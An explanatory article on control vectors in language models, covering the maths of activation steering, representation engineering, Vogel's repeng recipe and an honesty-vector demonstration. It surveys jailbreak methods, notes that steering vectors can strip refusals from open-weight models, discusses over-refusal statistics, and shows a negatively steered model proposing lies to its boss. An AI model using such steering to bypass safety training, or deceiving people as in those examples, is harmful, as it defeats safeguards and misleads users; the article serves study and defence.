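# Control vectors trained from synthetic contrast data, and their use in causing and resisting jailbreaks

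## What are activations, control vectors and jailbreaks?

A control vector is a list of numbers that someone adds to a language model's internal state while the model is running, to strengthen or weaken one kind of behaviour, such as cheerfulness, honesty or the tendency to refuse. Many papers call it a steering vector. The numbers come from comparing the model's internal state on pairs of prompts that differ, ideally, in only one respect. A template or another language model can write hundreds of these pairs, so nobody has to collect and label examples, and the whole process takes about a minute on a small model. Because a vector can shift refusal, the technique interests both people who study how safety training fails and people who want to strengthen it. A vector can make a model answer dangerous requests, and it may also keep a model refusing when a user tries to trick it into answering.

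### From a prompt to the next word

A chat model repeatedly computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Suppose a user types "How do I poach an egg?" The software around the model puts any standing instructions from the developer before the question, adds markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, and splits the result into tokens. The model then turns each token into a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of that list as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

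The lists pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the list for "egg" can draw on "poach" earlier in the sentence (though not the other way round, since a position reads only itself and what came before it). A small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the bookkeeping in one line:

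$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MLP}}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and the two other terms are what that layer's parts contributed.

After the last layer, the model rescales the activation at the final position, converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The first token of the reply therefore depends on a single activation at the end of the prompt, so whatever makes the model start a refusal must already be present in that activation.

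Since the layers work by adding, anyone with access to the stream can add to it too. A control vector $v$, multiplied by a number $c$ called the coefficient, is one more term in the sum:

$$h_{\ell} \leftarrow h_{\ell} + c\,v$$

Later layers process the altered total just as they would have processed the original. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

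### Concepts as directions

Adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations can make the model more cheerful without garbling its output. The usual explanation is that some concepts correspond to directions. An activation with $n$ entries is an arrow in a space of $n$ dimensions, and the further the arrow reaches along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The dot product of the activation and the direction measures this by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

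Suppose a toy model's activations have only two entries, and cheerfulness lies along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, a vector of length one. The activation $(3, 4)$ has a dot product with $v$ of $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$, so it is strongly cheerful. The activation $(-3, -4)$ gives $-5$, so it is strongly gloomy, and $(4, -3)$ gives $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$, so it is neutral. Adding $v$ to the neutral activation with a coefficient of 2 produces $(5.2, -1.4)$, whose dot product with $v$ is 2. In any number of dimensions, if $v$ has length one, adding it with a coefficient of $c$ raises the dot product by $c$ and doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to $v$.

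Adding a control vector can also change other concepts, because their directions need not be at right angles to it. If formality in the toy model lay along $(1, 0)$, the same step would have raised it from 4 to 5.2, unintentionally making the model more formal as well as more cheerful.

Researchers found regularities of this kind well before there were chat models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) cites work from 2013 on a language model that learned a list of numbers, or vector, for each word. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gave roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". The evidence was mixed even then. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

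Counterexamples contradict the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction. Several language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim almost certainly false for transformers, the family to which these models belong, but finds abundant evidence that a direction approximates some human-interpretable features well enough to be useful. Control vectors need only this weaker form. However, Lee and colleagues argue that "some features are directions" is close to irrefutable, and that success with one concept, in one model, at one layer, is little evidence of success with another concept, model or layer. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, the choice of concept made a large difference. Researchers using a linear test to read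 from the model whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62 to 75% of the time, compared with 99% when they tested whether the piece was "mine" or "yours".

A direction that tracks how strongly a concept is present is a reading vector. Adding a reading vector to the stream does not necessarily change the model's behaviour, so its effect has to be tested by experiment.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

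A model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one, so developers add refusal training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes traditional refusal training as teaching the model to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. The paper describes this approach as strong against openly malicious prompts but brittle when the intent is hidden. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced training that instead teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits.

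Developers also steer a model with a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message. It might tell a shop's assistant to talk only about the shop's products, or a general assistant to refuse unsafe requests. The model receives the system prompt as tokens, like the rest of its input, and the tokens in the user's message can counteract these instructions.

A jailbreak is a change to the input that makes a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recommend judging the model's answer against the original request rather than the disguised version, because the disguise may have made the request unrecognizable. Papers on control vectors often use the word more broadly, to include cases where the input stays the same and the vector alone produces the harmful answer.

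There is no settled list of types of jailbreak. Xu and colleagues and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) each sort attacks into seven categories, but the two sets hardly match. Both include some form of role-play, in which the user presents the request as fiction or asks the model to take on a character. Other attacks give instructions about the form of the answer. *JailBound* (2026) lists these separately, on the ground that such constraints can disrupt the usual route to a refusal. Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens, usually nonsensical to a reader, that an algorithm finds by trying changes and keeping those that make compliance more likely. Most lists also include persuasion, encoded text and slow escalation over many turns.

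The search for an optimised suffix usually uses the model's internals. Xu and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who can only send text and read replies, from white-box attackers, who have the model itself, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can sometimes run the search on a stand-in model and send the resulting suffix to the target as text. Control vectors require access to the model itself, because training one involves recording activations and using one involves changing them during computation. A customer of a commercial chat service can do neither, but the company that runs the service can do both, as can anyone who downloads a model with published weights.

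Using control vectors to break refusals is mainly a threat to open-weight models, whose holders can already alter them in other ways. As a defence, control vectors make sense mainly where a company runs the model and the attacker can only send it text, because an attacker running an open-weight model would leave the vector out.

### Two ways to be wrong

The standard score for a jailbreak is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A defence should lower this rate, but a model could bring it to zero by refusing every request, which would make it useless. Evaluating a defence therefore also requires the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, which would be 100% for that model.

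Real models can come close to refusing everything. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones. When both sets were put into the format of a known attack, it refused 99 of each. Its refusals no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but its score on the harmful set alone had improved. In the same attack format, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests and 30 harmless ones. The usual score, which counts only the harmful requests, puts Qwen slightly below Llama, although Qwen plainly behaved better because it refused far fewer harmless requests.

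The same paper deliberately omits attack success rates because the automatic judge it tried counted between 61% and 70% of answers to harmless prompts as successful jailbreaks, even though no attack had taken place. An attack success rate is only as reliable as the method used to judge which answers are harmful, and papers use different methods.

Defences show the trade-off too. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared eleven defences, none of them a control vector, on six open-weight models. Self-Defend, which has the model reflect on a request before answering, blocked unsafe questions most effectively. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, it cut the share of unsafe questions that got through from 11% to zero, but it could also make the model refuse outright more than half of a set of safe questions containing alarming words. The study used direct questions, not jailbreaks,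 so it does not show how Self-Defend copes with disguised requests.

### A short history

In May 2023 Turner and colleagues showed that they could redirect GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model with 48 layers, with a method they called activation addition. They ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added five times the difference to the model's activations at layer 6 while it continued the phrase "I hate you because". The continuation became affectionate. The method involves no training in the ordinary sense. The later paper *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) stresses that it needs no optimisation and works from a single pair of prompts. The method did not always work, and in an hour of trying Turner and colleagues found no vector that made the model speak French.

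Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "representation engineering" in October 2023, in *Representation Engineering*, a paper led from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. They contrasted their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its individual neurons and the circuits they form. Representation engineering instead uses patterns across the whole activation, both to read what a model represents and to control what it does. Zou and colleagues credited activation addition as a forerunner, but used many contrasting prompts instead of a single pair, and applied the method to honesty, power-seeking and harmlessness, among other things. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, note that "activation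 steering" and "activation engineering" sometimes refer to the same field.

AI researcher Theia Vogel made the method accessible to hobbyists with a blog post, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, published on vgel.me in January 2024 (date from the Practical AI podcast episode *Representation Engineering (Activation Hacking)*). The post came with repeng, a free software library that fits a control vector to a set of contrasting prompts and applies it to the model. It also includes a few lines of code that build the prompts from a template. In *Representation Engineering*, a short post on his blog, the developer Simon Willison (2024) called such vectors "surprisingly easy to both create and apply".

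The post also made two claims about jailbreaks that later work has tested. The first, which Vogel took from Zou and colleagues, was that a control vector is an easy way to get past a model's refusals. The second, Vogel's own, was that talking a model out of a control vector's influence is "at best, incredibly difficult". As evidence for each claim, the post printed one exchange with a single small model.

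## How does representation engineering find a direction for a concept?

Vogel's post adapted a procedure that Zou and colleagues call Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT). The name alludes to brain scanning, in which researchers show a person words or pictures and look for the brain activity that goes with them. To apply this idea to a language model, researchers design stimuli, collect the activations the stimuli produce, and fit a linear model, which here means finding a single direction, called a reading vector.

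### Designing the stimuli

The stimuli depend on whether the target is something the model can judge or something it does. Zou and colleagues call the first kind, such as truthfulness, happiness or risk, a concept. The stimuli for a concept are texts that contain more or less of it, each placed in a template. The template for happiness consists of an instruction to consider the happiness in a scenario, the scenario itself, and the unfinished sentence "The happiness of the scenario is". The next word would have to express a judgement, so the activation at that point should already contain one. When Zou and colleagues gave the scenarios without the template to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, one of Meta's open-weight chat models from 2023, the resulting direction was much less accurate.

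A function is a process, such as lying or seeking power. To find the direction for one, Zou and colleagues put the same text after two opposed instructions. For honesty, one instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. A true statement follows each instruction, as if the model had written it. Because the statement is the same, any difference between the two sets of activations over its words must come from the instruction.

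Zou and colleagues call the procedure unsupervised because nobody has to label the stimuli. This is nearly accurate for concepts, since fitting the direction uses no labels, but choosing the layer and the direction's sign afterwards requires a few labelled examples. The term is less accurate for functions, because knowing which instruction produced which activation gives the same information as a label.

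### Collecting the activations

Write $T_c(s)$ for the concept template filled with stimulus $s$, and $h(x)$ for the model's activation at the last token of a text $x$, at a given layer. The activations for a concept $c$ are

$$A_c = \{\,h(T_c(s)) \;:\; s \in S\,\}$$

where $S$ is the set of stimuli. Each stimulus contributes one activation per layer.

For a function $f$ there are two sets, one for each instruction:

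$$A_f^{+} = \{\,h(T_f^{+}(q, a_{1:k}))\,\}, \qquad A_f^{-} = \{\,h(T_f^{-}(q, a_{1:k}))\,\}$$

Here $T_f^{+}$ and $T_f^{-}$ are the templates with the two instructions, $q$ is a request, $a$ is the response to it, and $a_{1:k}$ is the response up to its $k$-th token. Each set covers all the requests and, for each response, every cut-off point from the first token to the last. Taking the last token of each shortened response covers every token of the full one, so a twelve-token response yields twelve activations under each instruction. The treatment differs because a model has to exercise a function each time it produces a token, whereas it can judge a text only after reading all of it.

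### Fitting the direction

Zou and colleagues then subtract the activations in pairs and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The inputs to PCA are

$$\{A_c^{(i)} - A_c^{(j)}\} \text{ for concepts,} \qquad \{(-1)^i\,(A_f^{+(i)} - A_f^{-(i)})\} \text{ for functions.}$$

For a concept, each pair contains two different stimuli, and random pairing often works well enough. For a function, each pair contains the same response token under the two instructions, and the factor $(-1)^i$ reverses the sign of every second difference. The first principal component of the differences is the reading vector $v$, and the reading score of a new text $x$ is the dot product $h(x)^{\top} v$. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough.

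The factor $(-1)^i$ looks like a technicality, but leaving it out can change the answer completely. To see why, compare PCA with the simplest alternative, difference in means. If $d_i$ is the positive activation of pair $i$ minus the negative one, the difference in means is just the average of the $d_i$, written $\bar d$. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that no other single vector brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance. The proof takes one line:

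$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i - v \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i - \bar d \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar d - v \rVert^2$$

Only the last term depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v = \bar d$. The theorem is about matching activations and does not establish what the model will write once they match.

Ordinary PCA finds the direction in which the differences vary most around their mean. Suppose four contrast pairs in a toy model with two-entry activations have the differences $(3,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,2)$. Their mean is $(2,1)$, which becomes $(0.89, 0.45)$ when scaled to length one. PCA first centres the data by subtracting $(2,1)$ from every difference, which leaves $(1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. These all lie on one line, and PCA returns its direction, $(0.71, -0.71)$. The cosine between this direction and the mean direction is 0.32, where 1 would mean the same direction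 and 0 a right angle. Centring removed the shift common to all four pairs, which was the best evidence of the concept, so PCA found only how the pairs differ from one another. Im and Li point out that in the ideal case, where every pair differs by exactly the same vector, centring leaves nothing and there is no first component.

Now reverse every second difference, which gives $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. The mean is zero, so centring removes nothing, and PCA returns $(0.96, 0.29)$, whose cosine with the original mean direction is 0.99. The trick works because PCA uses each difference only through the product $d_i d_i^{\top}$, which is the same for $d_i$ and $-d_i$. Reversing signs therefore cancels the mean and leaves everything else alone. What PCA analyses is then

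$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top} = \bar d\,\bar d^{\top} + C$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the original differences, the only part that ordinary PCA would have kept. In the example, the shared shift contributes a variance of 5 along the mean direction, and the disagreement between pairs contributes 2 along $(0.71, -0.71)$. The shared shift dominates, and the disagreement only tilts the answer slightly.

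PCA can return a direction far from the mean difference. If the differences were $(5,-2)$, $(5,-2)$, $(-1,4)$ and $(-1,4)$, the mean would still be $(2,1)$, but the disagreement among them would contribute 18 to the variance. Difference in means would give $(0.89, 0.45)$, as before. PCA with alternating signs would return $(0.78, -0.63)$, which has a cosine of 0.41 with that direction. In practice, PCA therefore needs cleaner contrast pairs than difference in means does.

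Other researchers avoid the centring problem in different ways. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by a random sign. One variant in the software framework described in *EasySteer* (2025) subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members. This leaves half the difference and minus half the difference, so every pair appears with both signs, and the four toy pairs would again give $(0.96, 0.29)$. The framework's other variant applies PCA directly to the differences, which with ordinary centring would give $(0.71, -0.71)$. Statisticians usually want centring, and *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) warns that without it the mean dominates the first component. When finding a control vector, however, the mean should dominate.

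PCA differs from a difference in means in two smaller, practical ways. First, PCA does not determine the vector's sign, since $v$ and $-v$ describe the variation equally well. EasySteer chooses the sign by checking which direction the positive examples lie in, and Zou and colleagues use labels. Second, PCA returns a vector of length one, whereas a difference in means is as long as the average shift between the two sets. *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich, 2025) therefore scales up its PCA vectors to suit the size of the model's activations before adding them.

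Im and Li also compared the methods by steering a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters towards seven behaviours and scoring its answers to multiple-choice questions. With difference in means, the model picked the answer showing the target behaviour 90% of the time for both refusal and corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. With PCA on the differences, the figures were 64% and 68%. The gap was much smaller for wealth-seeking, at 62% against 56%. However, the formula that Im and Li give for the PCA method has no alternating signs, so their result is clearer evidence against ordinary PCA than against the version that Zou and colleagues use for functions. Wehner and colleagues found seven papers, including Im and Li's, that compared ways of calculating a direction from two sets of activations. Difference in means did best in six of them.

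### Reading truthfulness from a model

The best-known test of LAT uses TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its multiple-choice form, a model picks the one true answer from several. The model's choice is normally the answer it gives the highest probability, but Zou and colleagues scored the answers with a truthfulness direction instead.

Zou and colleagues extracted the direction from three sets of stimuli. The first contained 50 questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, plus 25 more for choosing the layer and sign. The second contained five question-and-answer pairs of varying truthfulness that LLaMA-2-Chat-13B wrote on request, plus five more for the same choices. The third used the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with its true answer and a false one written by the same model. For comparison, they also asked the models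 to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-point scale.

| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% | 32.3% |
| Asking for a rating | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% | 47.2% |
| LAT, school questions | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% | 56.8% |
| LAT, model-written pairs | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 60.7% |

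The two small sets, which the model had written wholly or in part, did at least as well as the larger set of school questions. Their accuracy also varied less. Over 15 trials on the 7B model, the standard deviation was 4.0 points with the school questions and 0.9 with the model-written pairs. This is early evidence that synthetic stimuli can be good enough for finding a direction, and that very few may be needed.

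Zou and colleagues went further, concluding that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth and that their low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty. The results for ratings make this less compelling. Asking the models to rate truthfulness raised the average from 32.3% to 47.2%, more than half of the total gain from LAT. On the 13B model, asking did slightly better than LAT with the school questions. Standard scoring doesn't mention truth, and an answer can be improbable because of its wording as well as its content, so a low score need not mean that the model is concealing what its activations represent.

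The choice of layer and token also affects the result. With the sample questions, the 13B model scored 54.2% at the layer Zou and colleagues chose in advance, but 64.2% at the layer that turned out best. In another test, they added to the prompt a user's random guess at the answer. Accuracy fell from 49.7% to 37.8% when they read the 13B model at the last token, but stayed at 50.6% when they read it at the middle token of the word "truthfulness" in the template.

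On some other question sets, a small share of runs did far worse than average. Zou and colleagues attribute this to random samples of stimuli that happened to contain a superficial feature, which the first principal component then captured. PCA selects the direction of largest variation, whether or not that variation comes from the intended concept.

### Four kinds of evidence

A direction that separates true answers from false ones has passed only one sort of test. Zou and colleagues distinguish four:

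- **Correlation:** the direction predicts the concept, preferably on texts unlike the ones used to find it.
- **Manipulation:** adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour, which is evidence of a causal effect.
- **Termination:** removing the direction from the activations makes the model worse at the task, which suggests that the direction is necessary. The comparison is with lesion studies in neuroscience.
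- **Recovery:** after complete removal of the concept, putting the direction back restores performance, which suggests that the direction is sufficient.

For termination they subtract from an activation $h$ its component along $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h^{\top} v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

They ran three of the tests on directions for utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is for the person in it. For the manipulation test, they cut off 250 scenarios midway and had LLaMA-2-Chat-13B continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They then used a separate sentiment classifier to check whether adding the direction produced the more positive continuation.

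Of the five ways of finding a direction, difference in means did best overall. PCA and a clustering method had a clear effect in all three tests (prediction, steering and removal). Logistic regression, a standard classifier that finds weights for telling two classes apart, predicted most accurately, but its direction had little or no effect on what the model wrote. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" gave a direction that predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, so the model evidently did not need it.

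A reading vector can also respond to things other than the concept it is named for. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector by summing honesty scores over 20 middle layers. It responded to false statements, but also to phrases in which the model discussed the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless passages. High accuracy on a test set does not rule out such confusions, because a concept and its usual vocabulary tend to occur together.

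### Why a good detector can be a poor control

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction along which the concept varies, which may explain why the most accurate detector had the least effect. Suppose a concept raises or lowers only the first entry of a two-entry activation by 1, and an unrelated disturbance, such as the length of the text, adds the same random amount to both entries. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the disturbance and gives the concept exactly, so $(1,-1)$ is a perfect detector. But adding $(1,-1)$ to an activation also lowers the second entry, which the concept never changes. The concept varies along $(1,0)$, which is a mediocre detector because it picks up all of the disturbance.

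Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in three recent open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a continuous range of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula corrects heavily for the disturbances, as the detector $(1,-1)$ does. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference in means. To keep the comparison fair, they read off every direction's effect at the strength where it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

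For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best detector lay towards the small-$\lambda$ end and the best direction for steering lay nearer the difference in means. This ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best detectors scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best detector had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means, but for sentiment it steered about equally well, so the size of the loss of steering effect depends on the concept.

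The disturbance argument concerns how the activations vary. Another part of the explanation is what the later layers do with a change. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, express the effect of a small push $v$ as a product of three factors:

$$\Delta P \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

Here $\Delta P$ is the change in the total probability of the tokens that express the concept, and $r$ is a list with a 1 for each of those tokens and a 0 for every other token. $J$ describes how the model's output scores respond to small changes in the activation, so $Jv$ is how much the push changes those scores. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

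The first factor, capacity, is small when the later layers barely respond to the direction, which is true of most directions. Across four models, the median number of directions that effectively mattered at any one point was between 23 and 47, about 1% of those available. Directions found by difference in means had 26% more capacity than those found by linear probes, which are classifiers like the logistic regression above.

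Responsiveness, the second factor, is small when the concept's tokens are very unlikely in the context. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already in the model's top 2.5%. A control vector can therefore shift the model between likely continuations much more easily than it can introduce an unlikely topic. The third factor, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others. It varies with context and can be negative, in which case the vector suppresses the concept it was meant to strengthen.

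Shafran and Geva used this analysis to make probes better at steering. When they restricted a probe's training to directions with high capacity, its median steering performance rose by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while its accuracy as a detector fell by only 3%. Earlier in 2026, *How Language Models Choose Sides* reported a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B, using conflicting formatting instructions such as JSON against plain text. The direction that best separated the two sides steered badly and caused refusals and repetition, but the average of four probes, one for each conflict, worked.

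*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes predicting which concepts will respond to steering by measuring how well a concept's direction lines up with the model's final step, which converts activations into token scores. Across 24 pairs of opposed concepts, this measure predicted the maximum steering effect with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. A concept can be present in the activations without lining up in this way, and then difference in means fails even though a more flexible detector can find the concept.

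### Other ways to find a direction

Wehner and colleagues sort the methods that followed LAT into three families. The first, input reading, records the model's activations on texts that contrast in the concept and calculates a direction from them. This family includes LAT, difference in means, and the method used to find the refusal direction discussed in later sections. It also includes Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method that trains a linear probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The method then selects the heads with the most accurate probes and adds each probe's direction to the activations of its head.

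The second family, output optimisation, starts from the behaviour. Someone supplies examples of desired and undesired answers, and gradient descent, the procedure that also trains the models themselves, adjusts a vector in small steps until adding it makes the desired answers more likely. The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout:

$$v = \arg\min_{v'}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M(h + v')\big)$$

Here $M(h + v')$ is the model's output from the altered activation, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when that output is close to the desired output in the examples. One such method, BiPO, also requires subtracting the vector to have the opposite effect. Because the search tests each candidate by its effect on the output, it can't select a direction that predicts the concept without affecting the output. However, it can overfit its examples. An early version trained a separate vector for every input,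 and those vectors failed on other inputs.

Methods in the third family begin without a particular concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a very large dictionary of directions from many activations and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. The motivation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have entries, so the features have to overlap. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, note that superposition also explains why changing one feature can disturb others. A person or another language model then has to work out what each direction stands for, usually from the texts on which it is most active. Those texts do not always predict the effect of adding the direction. The dictionary may also lack the concept an engineer wants, such as honesty.

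Few studies compare the families, and those that do are often by researchers promoting one of the methods. Wehner and colleagues found only two neutral comparisons of input reading with output optimisation. Input reading was better at controlling sentiment, and optimised vectors were better at making the model write about concrete topics. On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, sparse autoencoder features did worse than difference in means at both tasks, but better than probes and PCA.

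## How is a control vector trained from synthetic prompts and applied?

Vogel's method is short and belongs to the input-reading family. The post on vgel.me includes the complete script, which trains an honesty vector as its example. It uses Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from the French company Mistral AI. About ten lines of code build the contrast pairs.

### Building the pairs

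Vogel's template is close to the one Zou and colleagues used for honesty. The user's turn reads "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "untruthful" instead of "honest". The model's reply starts with the opening of a factual sentence, such as "The Earth".

The openings come from a file of about 300 simple facts that Zou and colleagues had published. The script cuts each fact off after one token, after two, and so on, stopping about five tokens before the end, so a 16-token fact yields ten openings. Each opening goes into two prompts, one with "honest" and one with "untruthful", which form a contrast pair. If the facts averaged 14 tokens, 300 facts would make 2,400 pairs.

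Cutting the sentences short multiplies the data and should also make the recorded activations depend more on the persona. The script records only the activation at the last token of each prompt, where the model predicts the next token. An honest speaker and an untruthful one would probably continue "The Earth" differently, so the activation there should depend on the persona. After a finished statement, the persona has little effect on the next token. The variety of openings also keeps the direction from depending on any one word or topic.

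Vogel made other vectors the same way, including the happiness and car-dealership vectors used for the post's two claims about jailbreaks. A persona can be a phrase as well as an adjective. For a vector that makes the model write as if on psychedelic drugs, Vogel used "sober from psychedelic drugs" as the opposite persona, because "sober" alone would have brought in associations with alcohol. For creativity, Vogel used three pairs of adjectives. For laziness, Vogel used general-purpose openings but thought real tasks would have worked better. According to Safety CLI's *Repeng*, a record of changes to Vogel's library, version 0.2.0 added a set of coding questions to the example notebooks.

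### Why both prompts end with the same words

The activation at the last token reflects a great deal besides honesty, such as which word came last, what the sentence is about and what the grammar requires next. A rough model splits it into parts:

$$h(p, s) = b + a_p + g_s + r_{p,s}$$

Here $p$ is the persona and $s$ is the opening. The term $b$ is common to all the prompts, $a_p$ is the effect of the persona, and $g_s$ is the effect of the opening. The last term, $r_{p,s}$, allows the persona to matter more after some openings than after others. Subtracting the untruthful member of a pair from the honest one gives

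$$h(+,s) - h(-,s) = (a_+ - a_-) + (r_{+,s} - r_{-,s})$$

Because both prompts have the same opening, $g_s$ cancels. Real activations are not exact sums of this kind, so some of the opening's effect will remain, but most of it should cancel.

A toy model shows why both prompts in a pair should share an opening. Suppose the honest persona adds 1 to the first entry of the activation and the untruthful persona subtracts 1, while opening A adds 5 to the second entry and opening B subtracts 5. When the prompts in each pair share an opening, the differences are $(2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, which lie along the persona's axis. If we swap the untruthful prompts so that each honest prompt has a partner with the other opening, the differences become $(2,10)$ and $(2,-10)$. PCA then returns $(0,1)$, which is the direction of the opening and has no persona component.

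The swap does not change the difference in means, which is still $(2,0)$ because each opening still occurs once on each side. PCA needs matching within every pair, whereas a difference in means only needs the two sides to contain the same material overall.

The subtraction can't remove the other associations of "honest" and "untruthful", because $a_p$ includes them along with honesty. Adding more sentences doesn't help either, since every pair contains the same two adjectives.

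### Fitting one direction per layer

The script runs all the prompts through the model. At each layer, it subtracts the activations within each pair and keeps the first principal component of the differences. The control vector is therefore a list of vectors, one per layer. In Vogel's run, collecting the activations took 48 seconds and the PCA took 20. The process used no human labels and did not change the model's weights.

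As Vogel describes it, the recipe applies PCA directly to the differences, without the alternating signs that Zou and colleagues used, so centring removes the shift common to all the pairs. The vectors probably still work because of the term $r_{p,s}$. If one opening gives the difference $(1,0)$ and another gives $(3,0)$, centring leaves $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and PCA still finds the right axis because the persona's effect varies in size. This variation is a less dependable source of information than the average difference. Version 0.3.1 of repeng added an option, "pca_center", which the release notes recorded by Safety CLI describe as more accurate, but the original method remained the default.

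### Adding the vector to the model

To apply the vector, the software changes one line of the model's ordinary computation. With a coefficient $c$ and a direction $v_\ell$ for each chosen layer $\ell$, the algorithm is:

```
h = embeddings of all tokens so far
for each layer ℓ, from first to last:
    if ℓ is one of the chosen layers:
        h = h + c * v[ℓ]        (at every token)
    h = output of layer ℓ given h
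convert h at the last token into scores for the next token
```

The software repeats this addition for each new token of the reply. A positive coefficient moves the model towards the first persona, and a negative one moves it towards the second. Skipping the addition restores the original model exactly.

Vogel's script applies the vector at 13 layers, from the seventeenth-last to the fifth-last. The additions accumulate because the residual stream is a running total. Each direction has a length of one, so with a coefficient of 2, the additions would sum to a vector of length 26 if all 13 pointed the same way and the layers in between did not change them.

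### The honesty vector at different strengths

Vogel tested the vector on a question from Zou and colleagues. The model has to decide what it would tell its boss if it were late for work after a party and wanted to keep its job.

| Coefficient | What the model proposed |
|---|---|
| −2 | Claiming that the sky was green, that it had not gone out, and that it had a secret weapon in its pocket |
| −1.5 | Claiming that the party was a work event and that it had stayed late to finish projects |
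| −0.3 | Apologising for staying out later than planned at "a social gathering" |
| 0 | Apologising for staying up late because of "unforeseen circumstances" |
| 2 | Promising to be honest, apologising and undertaking to do better |
| 3 | Sentence after sentence about a global pandemic that had caused a global pandemic |

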